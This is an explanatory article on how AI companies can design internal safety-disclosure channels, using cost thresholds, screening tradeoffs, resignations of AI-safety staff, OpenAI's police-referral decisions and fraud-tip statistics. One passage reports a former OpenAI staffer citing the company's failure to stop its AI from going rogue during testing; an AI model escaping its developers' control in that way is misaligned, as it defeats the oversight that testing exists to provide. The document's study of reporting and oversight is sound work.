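# Designing AI lab disclosure channels that balance false alarms against missed safety warnings

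## What a safety disclosure channel does and how it can fail

A safety disclosure channel is a set route for workers to report safety concerns to someone able to act on them. A company that develops advanced AI may run one internally, as a hotline, a compliance office or a board committee, and an authority may run one externally. For example, California's attorney general has a whistleblower hotline, and OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists it among the outside bodies that the company's staff may contact. A concern submitted through a channel is a report, or tip, whether or not it proves correct.

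Channels can fail by missing warnings or by attracting false alarms. A missed warning is a real danger that someone knew about but that led to no action, because nobody reported it, someone screened the report out, or the people who received it did nothing. A false alarm is a report that takes up review time but points to no real, unaddressed danger. The two are linked because false alarms use up review capacity, the number of reports that qualified people can properly investigate in a given time. An office that can investigate five reports a month and receives fifty will miss real dangers. If it makes reporting harder to reduce that number, some real dangers will go unreported and it will have no record of them.

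Securities regulators, fraud investigators and banks have worked on this problem for decades, and most of the measurements come from them. AI companies are newer to it.

### One report, from doubt to decision

Suppose an AI company is about to release a model. Its staff first run a dangerous-capability test, a set of tasks meant to show whether the model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid. They plan to test for two weeks. An engineer who maintains the computers sees in the logs that the test stopped after five days, then reads a release summary that describes the model as safe. She suspects that somebody cut the test short to keep the launch date.

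So far, only the engineer has this doubt, and she has not reported it. She does not know whether the testing team finished the run on other machines or decided that five days had been enough to answer the question. She may also fear retaliation, which is any adverse treatment for reporting, from dismissal to exclusion from meetings. If she lets the matter go, the company will not receive the warning, and no statistic will record it.

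More likely she asks the head of the testing team. Many doubts like hers should end there with little effort. The head of testing may simply tell her that the team finished the run elsewhere and give her the results. But the head of testing may also be responsible for meeting the launch date, and can easily tell a junior colleague "we looked at that," a vague reassurance that can lose the warning as surely as not replying.

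Unsatisfied, the engineer opens the company's reporting form. It has a box for the law or policy that somebody broke, and she cannot name one. She may give up, or she may file a report without the dates and the name of the test, because only six people could see those logs and any detail would point to her. Such a report can also waste effort, since a reviewer needs far more time to understand a concern without its details and may never succeed.

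The next step is triage, an initial sorting of reports by severity, credibility and urgency before full investigation. The person on duty is a compliance lawyer whose other reports that month concern expenses, harassment and lost laptops. The lawyer may see a test that ran for five days instead of fourteen as a scheduling matter and put the report at the bottom of the list. A lawyer who cannot judge technical claims could just as easily make the opposite mistake and pass on every report containing the word "safety", which would save the investigators no work.

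The investigator has to find out whether the nine missing days matter, which depends on which tasks remained and whether the model's scores were still rising when the run stopped. The people who ran the test are best placed to judge, but if the investigator relies on their word, very little has been checked. Explaining the set-up to an outside expert may take a week, and the launch is three days away.

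If the investigator confirms the gap, the finding still has to reach someone with the authority to hold the release before launch. If it goes to a manager who can only take note of it, or arrives after launch, the company has missed the warning even though every earlier step worked. The most expensive waste can also happen at this stage, if the company delays the launch to complete the test and then learns that the model can do nothing dangerous.

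That would not reasonably make the engineer's report a false alarm. The company was about to release a model without knowing what it could do, which was a real and unaddressed danger on the day she reported it. If a company judges reports by how things turned out, its staff will learn to report only what they can already prove.

Somebody must also tell the engineer the outcome. Otherwise she cannot know whether the company made a sound decision or neglected her report, and she may go to an authority or a newspaper with a concern that the company has already dealt with.

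### Four kinds of false alarm

The term "false alarm" covers more than reports from dishonest or foolish people. In the simplest case, an engineer makes an honest mistake. She reports that a team didn't finish a run because she has no access to the results from the other machines where the team finished it. Punishing her would be pointless. Giving staff a quick way to check such facts before they file would prevent many similar reports.

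Duplicates arise when four employees notice the same logs and each file a report. The later reports reveal no further danger, so an office that investigates all four from scratch wastes most of its work. A reviewer should still attach the duplicates to the first report and check what each adds, because two people who reach the same conclusion independently provide better evidence than one.

Disagreement with a decision made on full information is the hardest kind of report to handle. Here the responsible managers knew that the run had stopped early, weighed the reasons for and against, and went ahead. The engineer thinks they chose wrongly. An investigator has no hidden fact to uncover, and OpenAI cautions staff in its policy that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. But the engineer may be right about the danger. The report also counts as mere disagreement only if the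 managers had the full information, and usually the managers themselves will be the ones who say they did. A reviewer can at least check who knew about the nine missing days and when they knew. If the person who approved the release did not know, the engineer's report counts as a warning.

The last of the four, knowing falsehood, is a report whose author invents the facts, perhaps to hurt a rival. OpenAI's policy denies protection to such reports, and deterrence makes sense against them, but not against the other three. However, the threat of punishment can also deter honest people who are unsure of their facts, as nearly everyone with an early warning is.

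### How an AI safety warning differs from a fraud tip

The engineer is in a similar position to a bookkeeper who discovers that her employer has billed the government for work it never did. Both have something to report about their employer and may fear for their jobs, but their reports are otherwise quite different.

| | The bookkeeper's fraud tip | The engineer's safety warning |
|---|---|---|
| Law | False billing is illegal | Stopping a test early often breaks no law |
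| Harm | Money has gone, and an auditor can count it | There is some probability of serious harm later |
| Expertise | An accountant can usually follow the records | A reviewer must understand the test and the model |
| Who knows | Often several departments, a bank and suppliers | Sometimes a handful of people in one team |
| Afterwards | The state may recover money and share it with the reporter | Usually nobody collects a penalty |

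Lessons from finance transfer poorly to AI safety warnings mainly because the harm is probabilistic. Investigators can often establish whether a fraud took place, so researchers can count how many tips were right and ask which features the good ones shared. AI risk estimates are harder to check. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports one that Evan Hubinger gave publicly in September 2026. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. No audit can confirm that figure, and ten years without such a catastrophe would not refute it, because a 10 percent risk leaves a 90 percent chance that it doesn't happen. Accuracy rates from financial programmes are therefore a poor guide to how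 accurate AI safety warnings will be.

The missing penalty matters nearly as much, but only for paying reporters. Reward programmes commonly pay them out of the money the state recovers. Without a recovery, a programme loses both that source of funds and a convenient measure of what the tip was worth.

Whether a whistleblower is protected can depend on whether the conduct they report is illegal. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the news site Transformer (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*) that rules built around breaches of existing law might not easily cover someone who warns of a catastrophe. Haykel added that even a rule about dangers to public health might leave out more exotic risks, such as those from highly persuasive AI systems. California has narrowed this gap somewhat. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence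 Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, places legal duties on the largest AI developers, so some of what an engineer might report there is now a breach of law.

Financial fraud and AI safety differ less in expertise and secrecy. Some frauds involve financial instruments that few people understand, and a bookkeeper in an office of four is as easy to identify as an engineer on a small AI team. Lessons about staffing and confidentiality should carry over to AI labs if the designer allows for scarcer experts and smaller teams. However, secrecy makes a missed warning more serious in AI. When an employee keeps quiet about a fraud, an auditor, a bank or a cheated customer may still find it, but nobody outside an AI company can examine a model it has not released. AI labs therefore have a reason to tolerate more false alarms than a fraud office would.

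### Warnings that became public

Employees of AI companies have asked for better channels since at least 4 June 2024, when thirteen current and former staff published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Six withheld their names, and TIME reported that eleven of the thirteen came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments, so employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stop those employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves, and that ordinary whistleblower protections do not help "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks are not yet regulated.

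The signers asked companies to accept four principles. Companies would not use agreements to forbid criticism about risks, a sensitive issue after OpenAI had retreated from exit terms that threatened departing employees' stock options. They would set up a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They would support open criticism. And they would not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other processes have failed. In return, the signers conceded that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it before going public.

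OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), it also pointed out that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders. DeepMind did not respond to requests for comment. OpenAI's hotline met part of the signers' request, but they wanted a channel that also reached people outside the company, with anonymity they could verify themselves.

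Two years later, the departures had become more public. In February 2026, researchers who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic left publicly within about a week of each other, as Barrett reported in *AI safety shake-up* (2026). In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had 159 million views, according to Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026). Neither company commented immediately, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), though Anthropic had recently promised to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflict.

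A disclosure channel built to find violations would probably have closed Coxon's warning as a disagreement, because his account contains no shortened test or concealed result for an investigator to look into. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he feared that the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners later. He had been at the company for four months and left before any of his equity vested, so he had no obvious financial motive. Hubinger publicly agreed with him and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so at least one senior person already held the same view. Coxon's larger point, in Stanciuc's summary, was that private companies should not be making this decision alone, and no internal channel can settle that.

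David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI came closer to something a channel could handle. Robinson had led transparency work on the safety team and, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), wrote the safety reports for twelve launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic* published on 3 October 2026, he pointed to OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing and urged AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. An investigator can examine a failed safeguard, but Robinson's main complaint, a culture of sprinting from launch to launch, is much harder to write up as a single report. OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring, according to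 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*. It also promised not to let its models become more capable than it could safely manage.

On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, according to more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson cited new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back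 even to its own disadvantage. The sources are numerous but anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many had seen the evidence first-hand and how many were repeating what colleagues had told them. An internal reviewer could find out by asking them.

All these concerns were raised publicly, and the published accounts do not show whether anyone had tried an internal channel first. Managers may have heard the worries. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026), relaying an investigation by *The New York Times*, describes AI employees organising through internal messages, encrypted chats and private dinners, and some of them urging senior executives to pause development. However, a group chat is not a disclosure channel, because nobody in it has a duty to record, assess or answer a concern.

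A journalist with long experience of whistleblowers writes in Transformer that almost all of them had tried an official channel and failed before they approached the press. This is one reporter's experience, and it doesn't show whether Coxon, Robinson or the Axios sources did the same. Company figures would help, but when Transformer published the article, OpenAI had not committed to releasing statistics on the use of its channels. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether employees are afraid to use a channel or have used it without changing anything. If employees are afraid, they need better protection when they report concerns. If their reports change nothing, the channel needs to reach someone with the power to stop a launch.

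## Setting the threshold for investigating a report

A channel that reaches someone with the power to stop a launch still needs a way to choose which reports to investigate. The usual starting point is a comparison of expected costs. Suppose that an investigation costs C, that a report has probability p of being real, and that investigating a real one would avoid a loss of L. On average the investigation avoids a loss of p × L. The company should go ahead when that is more than the cost, which means when

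p > C / L

The threshold is the cost of an investigation divided by the loss it would avoid. If an investigation costs $50,000 and would avoid a loss of $100 million, the threshold is 0.05 percent, or one chance in 2,000. A company should then investigate a report even if it is 99.9 percent sure the report is unfounded.

L is the loss that an investigation would avoid, which is usually smaller than the harm the reporter fears. Investigators may fail to find a real danger, and managers may fail to act on it. If investigators find a real danger seven times in ten, and the company then prevents half of the harm, investigating a real $100 million danger avoids only $35 million in losses on average. The threshold rises to about 0.14 percent, which is still very low.

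A company should decide separately whether to investigate a report and whether to hold the launch during the investigation. A report can easily justify $50,000 of experts' time without justifying a delay that could cost millions.

### An invented lab with room for 60 investigations

In this invented example, a lab receives 200 reports a year, and 4 of them are serious, meaning that they describe a real, serious and unaddressed danger. The base rate, or share of reports that are serious, is therefore 2 percent, which is forty times the threshold of 0.05 percent. Investigating all 200 would cost $10 million and could avoid losses of $400 million, so on cost alone the lab should investigate every report.

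The lab can investigate only 60 reports a year, because few people understand both the models and how to run an investigation, and it cannot hire more of them quickly. Once those 60 places are full, investigating one report means dropping another that might have revealed a danger. Losing that chance matters far more than the $50,000 cost of an investigation.

A reviewer reads every report first and passes the promising ones to the investigators. This screen lets through 90 percent of the serious reports and 20 percent of the rest, so about 43 reports go forward. The investigators have time for all of them and catch 3.6 of the 4 serious reports in an average year. If the lab chose 60 reports at random instead, it would catch an average of 1.2.

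Only about 8 percent of the 43 investigations find a serious danger. This share is the screen's precision. An executive who saw only this number might conclude that the reviewer was wasting the investigators' time, even though the lab is catching nine out of ten serious reports.

Even the reports that the reviewer turns away would be worth investigating if the lab had enough staff. In an average year, the reviewer turns away about 157 reports, of which 0.4 are serious. That rate of 0.25 percent is five times the cost threshold.

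Now suppose that the lab's leaders encourage staff to report any doubt they have. Reports rise to 600, of which 5 are serious. The increase consists of one more serious report and 399 others. The same screen now lets through about 124 reports, more than twice the 60 that investigators can handle. If the lab picks 60 of those at random, it catches only about 2.2 serious reports on average.

| In an average year | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
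|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 200 | 600 |
| Serious reports among them | 4 | 5 |
| Base rate | 2% | 0.8% |
| Reports that pass the screen | 43 | 124 |
| Reports investigated | 43 | 60 |
| Precision | 8% | 4% |
| Serious reports caught | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Serious reports missed | 0.4 | 2.8 |

The lab now misses seven times as many serious reports, even though staff did what their leaders asked and the reviewer worked as well as before. An office that takes reports in order of arrival until its time runs out is choosing almost at random, since a report's arrival date has little to do with its quality. Letting the surplus wait does not help much if the launch goes ahead in the meantime.

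The mistake was to invite 400 extra reports without changing anything else. The campaign was not necessarily wrong, since one of those reports was serious, and that rate of 0.25 percent is also well above the cost threshold.

The lab could add investigators. With capacity for 99 investigations, it would again catch 3.6 serious reports, and with capacity for 124, it would catch 4.5. Reaching 124 would take 64 additional investigations and cost $3.2 million, which is small compared with even one avoided loss of $100 million. The supply of qualified people limits how far the lab can expand.

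The lab could also improve the screen. If the reviewer still passed 90 percent of the serious reports but only 9 percent of the rest, about 58 reports would go forward. These would fit into the 60 places, and the lab would catch 4.5 serious ones without adding investigators. It might achieve this with a reviewer who understands model testing, a form that asks for the name and date of the test, or a short call to the reporter before the reviewer decides.

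Ranking the reports takes less work than either alternative. A reviewer who passes 124 reports usually thinks some are stronger than others, and choosing among them at random ignores that judgment. If the reviewer ranks the reports and the investigators start from the top, the lab catches more serious reports with almost no extra work. Investigators would catch 4.5 serious reports with a perfect ranking and 2.2 with a worthless one. With a ranking by a reviewer of ordinary skill, they would catch about 4, on the assumptions set out below.

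### Catches against false alarms

Radar operators faced the same choice when they had to decide whether a faint mark on the screen was an aircraft or noise. Operators who reported faint marks more readily would miss fewer bombers but would more often send up fighters for nothing. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, graphs this tradeoff as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

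For a disclosure channel, the vertical axis of the graph is the share of serious reports that the reviewer passes, and the horizontal axis is the share of other reports that the reviewer passes. Each level of strictness gives one point on a curve. A reviewer who passes nothing is at the bottom left, and one who passes everything is at the top right. A reviewer who guesses moves along the straight diagonal between those corners. The more skilled the reviewer, the further the curve bends away from the diagonal towards the top left corner, where the reviewer passes every serious report and no others.

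The table below shows four points on one curve for the invented lab after its campaign. It assumes, as textbooks do, that the reviewer scores each report and that the scores of serious and other reports form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. If more than 60 reports pass the threshold, the lab picks 60 of them at random to investigate.

| Serious reports that pass | Other reports that pass | Total that pass | Serious reports caught |
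|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 5% | 33 | 3.4 |
| 79% | 9.4% | 60 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 20% | 124 | 2.2 |
| 97% | 40% | 243 | 1.2 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all four rows and differs only in strictness. The lab catches the largest number of serious reports when the reviewer passes exactly as many reports as the lab can investigate. A stricter reviewer rejects serious reports while investigators sit idle. If the reviewer is more lenient, more reports pass than the lab can investigate, and some serious ones are left out by chance.

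The best threshold therefore depends on how many reports arrive. Before the campaign, with 200 reports, the same reviewer could have filled all 60 places by passing 3.8 of the 4 serious reports and 29 percent of the rest. A lab that never changes its threshold will be too strict in quiet years and too lenient in busy ones.

Making the reviewer stricter moves the lab along its existing curve, reducing false alarms but missing more warnings at the screen. Improving the screen gives the lab a new curve. The better screen in the example passes 90 percent of serious reports and 9 percent of the rest. The original reviewer could cut the other reports it passes to 9 percent only by losing more than a fifth of the serious ones.

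Managers can easily mistake a reviewer who has become stricter for one who has become more skilful. If they tell the reviewer to "send fewer weak reports," investigators will see fewer false alarms in either case. Somebody has to check the reports the reviewer rejected to find out which change occurred.

### Where the rule is weak

A real lab would not know, as the invented lab does, that 4 of its 200 reports are serious. It would learn the truth only about the reports it investigated, and it would have very few serious cases to learn from. If a lab receives an average of 4 serious reports a year, the number will be below 2 or above 7 by chance in about one year out of seven. A lab that found 2 serious reports one year and 6 the next would have no good reason to think that anything had changed.

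A lab can decide which reports to investigate without knowing the base rate precisely. At a threshold of 0.05 percent, the lab could be wrong about its base rate by a factor of ten and still conclude that the average report was worth the money. When capacity is the limit, the lab only has to rank reports by how likely they are to be real, which doesn't require an estimate of the base rate. The base rate matters most when the lab decides how many investigators to employ.

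The avoided loss is also a guess. If it were $1 million instead of $100 million, the threshold would be 5 percent, and the average report at the invented lab would no longer be worth investigating. At $1 billion, the threshold would be 0.005 percent. Ranking reports is again more reliable than using a fixed threshold, because an error that inflates every loss tenfold leaves the order unchanged. The order does change when errors affect some reports more than others. For example, a reviewer who finds cyberattacks easier to picture than a slow failure of oversight will tend to rank the cyberattacks first.

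The rule fails when the claimed harm is very large. Suppose a reporter writes that a model could kill everyone. Eight billion lives, valued at $10 million each, come to $80 quadrillion, so the threshold probability for a $50,000 investigation falls below one in a trillion. No reviewer can tell a probability of one in a trillion from zero, so the lab would have to investigate every report that mentioned extinction, however weak its evidence, and put it ahead of a well-documented report about a stolen model. Staff would soon learn to mention extinction to get their reports investigated. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imagined mugger who has no weapon but promises an astronomical reward to anyone who hands over a wallet.

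A lab can limit the effect of exaggerated claims by judging a report's probability and harm separately. The reviewer should base the probability on things that somebody can check, such as a log, a date or a named test, and not on how much harm the report alleges. For harm, a few broad bands are enough, with everything from mass casualties upward in the top band. The reviewer then ranks reports by probability within each band, and the lab reserves some investigations for the lower bands. A thousand deaths and the end of humanity can share the top band because reports of either would go to the front of the queue anyway, and no reviewer can measure the difference well enough to use it.

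The value of an investigation also depends on what it would change. Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction is far too high to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging, but an investigator could do little about a danger that the company's leaders already knew of. The avoided loss, L, is therefore small even though the harm is enormous. Such a warning should go directly to the people who decide whether to build the system.

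### OpenAI's threshold for calling the police

One AI company's threshold decision has become public in some detail, though it concerned a ChatGPT user rather than the company's own conduct. In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some read the chats as a sign of real violence to come and urged leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and the company banned the account.

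The authorities say Van Rootselaar killed five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, and then killed herself. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported that the 18-year-old had already killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, and that around two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI said it told the police about a user only when it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Its vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that human reviewers had examined the account and "did not identify credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). The company also told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause.

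The low base rate makes these problems worse. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so a check that wrongly flagged one user in a million would still send the police to hundreds of people who had planned nothing. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information about him to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil, where the authorities held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have led to the detention of an innocent man.

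However, a bar of "credible and imminent" requires equally strong evidence whether the feared harm is one injury or a massacre, whereas the expected-cost rule requires a lower probability as the harm grows. If a needless police visit were a hundredth as bad as failing to report a real attacker, OpenAI should have called the police about anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of being one. This ratio is only an illustration, and people who care more about privacy would choose a different one, but a company cannot explain why it set its bar where it did without stating a ratio.

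It is also unclear how much harm a referral would have prevented. The Wall Street Journal reported that local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns from it. Officers who knew that history might have found crucial information in the chats, or might have learned little from them.

OpenAI did act on the flag by banning the account, a step that takes little effort and therefore needs less evidence. The ban failed as a safeguard because Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public. OpenAI is now adding more such steps. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user fixates on violence, and the company may pause the account if this happens several times, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). A disclosure channel can similarly use low-effort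 steps, such as phoning the person who made the report or preserving a log, when a report seems too weak for a full investigation.

By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had also changed its criteria for calling the police. Reviewers no longer need to see a user discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it to the police under these criteria. She dated the work with experts to "several months" before the letter, and the attack happened sixteen days before the letter, so at least part of the change probably came before the attack. She did not say whether OpenAI had re-examined the accounts it had banned under the old criteria. Any office that lowers its threshold should reopen the reports that narrowly missed the old one.

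Dropping the requirement for a target, means and timing lets OpenAI catch more threats but also produces more false alarms. Bringing in experts may make the screening itself better at telling real threats from false alarms. The process described in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) may also help with this. Trained staff review each automated flag in context and pass a limited number of cases to a deeper investigation with structured criteria.

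Outsiders cannot tell how well any of this works. OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. But as Rijo points out, it did not say how many led to arrests or charges, how the number compared with earlier quarters, or how many users and chats the referrals came from. Outsiders would need the outcomes to work out the referrals' precision, and an earlier figure to tell how far the threshold has moved. OpenAI has promised a first safety report in early 2027 but has not listed the figures it will include.

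The victims' families and others dispute the company's account of the original decision. Complaints filed in April allege that OpenAI wanted to avoid having to contact the police each time its safety team spotted such a user, according to Claims Journal (2026). A large number of cases is a good reason to rank them, but it would not excuse failing to report one of the most serious. Thirty more complaints in September allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended calling the police, but the team responsible for public relations overruled them. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that leaders rejected an internal recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that the head of that team had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role.

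The remedy depends on who is right. If the plaintiffs are right, the screen worked and the people above it were at fault, so a lower threshold would not have helped. If OpenAI is right, the reviewers applied the company's criteria properly, but the criteria were too strict. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the police, but his apology does not settle which account is correct. The chats may help, since Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that the company has failed to keep them confidential. A written record from June 2025 would help more if it showed who made the decision, on what evidence and against whose advice.

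A report about a company's own conduct would be harder to judge fairly than one about a user. OpenAI's reviewers had the chats, and assessing users was their job. Much of the evidence for a report like the engineer's about the shortened test would have to come from the colleagues she accused. OpenAI's leaders had played no part in what Van Rootselaar wrote, but the executives who set the threshold for the engineer's report may be the ones who wanted the launch, which would give them a reason to set it too high.

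## Judging how good tips are in financial and fraud programmes

A company could check its threshold against other programmes if somebody had measured how often their reports turn out to be right. The invented lab's figure, that 2 percent of reports were serious, was an assumption. Securities regulators, fraud examiners and hotline companies mostly publish other figures, such as how many tips arrived or how many frauds were discovered through a tip, and people often misquote these as accuracy rates.

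### Two people and 33,000 tips

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, pays people whose information leads to large penalties. It received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two people also sent many tips in the previous two years, according to footnotes in the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

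| Fiscal year | All tips | From the two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | Under 11,000 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |

The total rose by 36 percent in 2024, although everyone else sent slightly fewer tips than the year before. In 2025 the total rose by only 8 percent, while tips from everyone else rose by more than a third. The totals were therefore a misleading measure of the public's willingness to report in both years.

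The SEC has not disclosed what the two people alleged or whether any of it was useful. In 2024 the two averaged about 19 tips a day each, and it is hard to see how anyone could gather fresh evidence at that pace, though some of the tips may still have been useful.

A small channel is even easier to distort. An employee who filed one report a week would account for about a quarter of the invented lab's 200 reports a year. The lab should therefore count the people reporting and the separate concerns they raise, as well as the total number of reports.

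The SEC also publishes a breakdown of tips by subject, and market manipulation was the largest category in both years. The people who send the tips choose the categories, so the breakdown shows what they suspected rather than what investigators found. In 2024, about 4,200 tips had no category.

### Why awards divided by tips is not an accuracy rate

Dividing the number of award winners by the number of tips is an unreliable way to judge tip quality, because a few prolific filers can change the result. In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people. Dividing 48 by the 27,000 tips gives 0.18 percent, or about one in 560. If neither of the two serial filers won an award, leaving out their tips raises the figure to 0.32 percent, or about one in 310, even though the quality of everyone else's tips is unchanged.

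The two numbers also count different things. The 48 are people and the 27,000 are tips, and one person may send several tips about the same fraud. Also, nobody can apply for an award until a case has ended in penalties, so the awards in any year mostly concern tips from earlier years.

To earn an award, a correct tip must also contain original information that contributed to the case, and the penalties must exceed $1 million. A correct tip about a small fraud earns nothing, and neither does one that only repeats what the staff already know. In one case from fiscal 2025, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions to investigators and identified key witnesses and documents, but received no payment because the SEC had not yet collected any money.

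The amount paid is no better a measure of quality. The SEC awarded more than $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024, four times as much as it awarded to 48 people in 2025. A single case accounted for $98 million of the 2024 total.

In the 2024 figures, 27 of the 47 award recipients had caused the SEC to open an investigation or examination, and the other 20 had contributed to one that was already open. A channel that rejected every report on a known subject would have lost the reports from those 20 people.

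To measure accuracy, the SEC would have to follow every tip from one year until it was closed, then count how many led to an investigation and how many of those investigations confirmed the allegation. It would also have to re-examine a sample of the tips it had set aside. Its annual reports contain none of these counts.

About 38 percent of the 2024 award winners were outsiders, a group that can include investors, competitors and people who study the markets. They can work from company accounts and share prices. Outsiders cannot examine an unreleased AI model, so an AI channel would depend more heavily on employees.

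### What company investigators confirm

Data from companies' own hotlines come closer to measuring whether reports are right, because somebody records a finding when each case closes. The largest collection comes from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and software for managing reports. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 customers received in 2025. NAVEX has a commercial interest in showing that hotlines work, and its customers may not be typical, because they cared enough about reporting to buy a hotline.

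The usual measure is the substantiation rate, the share of closed reports that investigators confirmed at least in part. The median rate across organisations was 44 percent in 2025, down from 46 percent the year before.

A tenth of organisations confirmed 8 percent of their reports or fewer, and another tenth confirmed 83 percent or more. The gap probably arises because companies receive different kinds of complaint and their investigators demand different amounts of proof. Employees in one company are unlikely to be ten times as accurate as those in another.

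The formula also inflates the substantiation rate, because NAVEX leaves out reports that investigators closed for lack of information. Suppose a company closes 100 reports, of which it confirms 30, rejects 38 and abandons 32 for lack of information. Its substantiation rate is 30 out of 68, or 44 percent, although it confirmed only 30 percent of the reports. NAVEX does not publish how many reports it leaves out.

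Reports from people who gave their names had a median substantiation rate of 50 percent, against 34 percent for anonymous ones, probably because investigators can question a person whose name they know. In the median organisation, only 31 percent of anonymous reporters returned to the system after filing, so most never saw a follow-up question. The true gap may be wider than 16 points, since anonymous reports are also more likely to lack information.

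However, part of the gap probably comes from the subject of the reports. The table below uses NAVEX's figures for all reports together.

| Subject of report | Share that are anonymous | Substantiation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Health and safety | 30% | 64% |
| Accounting and auditing | 29% | 46% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
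| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |

People usually give their names when they report a threat or a data leak, which investigators can often verify. They more often stay anonymous when they report discrimination, where the investigator has to establish why a manager treated someone badly. Anonymous reports are therefore substantiated less often partly because motives are hard to prove. Retaliation reports have the lowest substantiation rate, at one in six, but this doesn't show that the other people who made them were wrong.

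The rates can also change for reasons that have little to do with reporters. The rate for accounting reports fell from 61 percent in 2024 to 46 percent in 2025. A change in which companies supplied data, or in how they closed cases, is a more likely cause than a sharp drop in reporters' truthfulness within a year.

A substantiation rate is not a base rate either, because a confirmed report may be trivial. NAVEX's category for hard-to-classify reports has included complaints about too few snacks in the breakroom and feral cats in a company car park, and such complaints may well be true. If an AI company announced that it had confirmed half of its reports, nobody could tell from that figure whether it had found any serious danger.

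The pattern across subjects is more useful for AI labs than the overall figure. Reports about physical conditions and data tend to prove accurate more often than reports about motives. The engineer's report that a test stopped after five days resembles the first kind, since a reviewer can settle it from the logs, while her suspicion that somebody cut the test short to keep the launch date is closer to a report about motives. A reviewer who recorded the two claims separately could confirm the first without proving the second.

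### Suits that the government joins

The investigators in NAVEX's data work for the organisations that the reports concern, whereas the Justice Department investigates claims that private people bring under the US False Claims Act. A private person who knows that a company has cheated the government can sue on the government's behalf (a qui tam suit) and keep a share of any money recovered. The complaint stays secret at first while the department investigates and decides whether to join. Private people began 8 percent of new cases under the Act in fiscal 1987 and about 83 percent in fiscal 2012.

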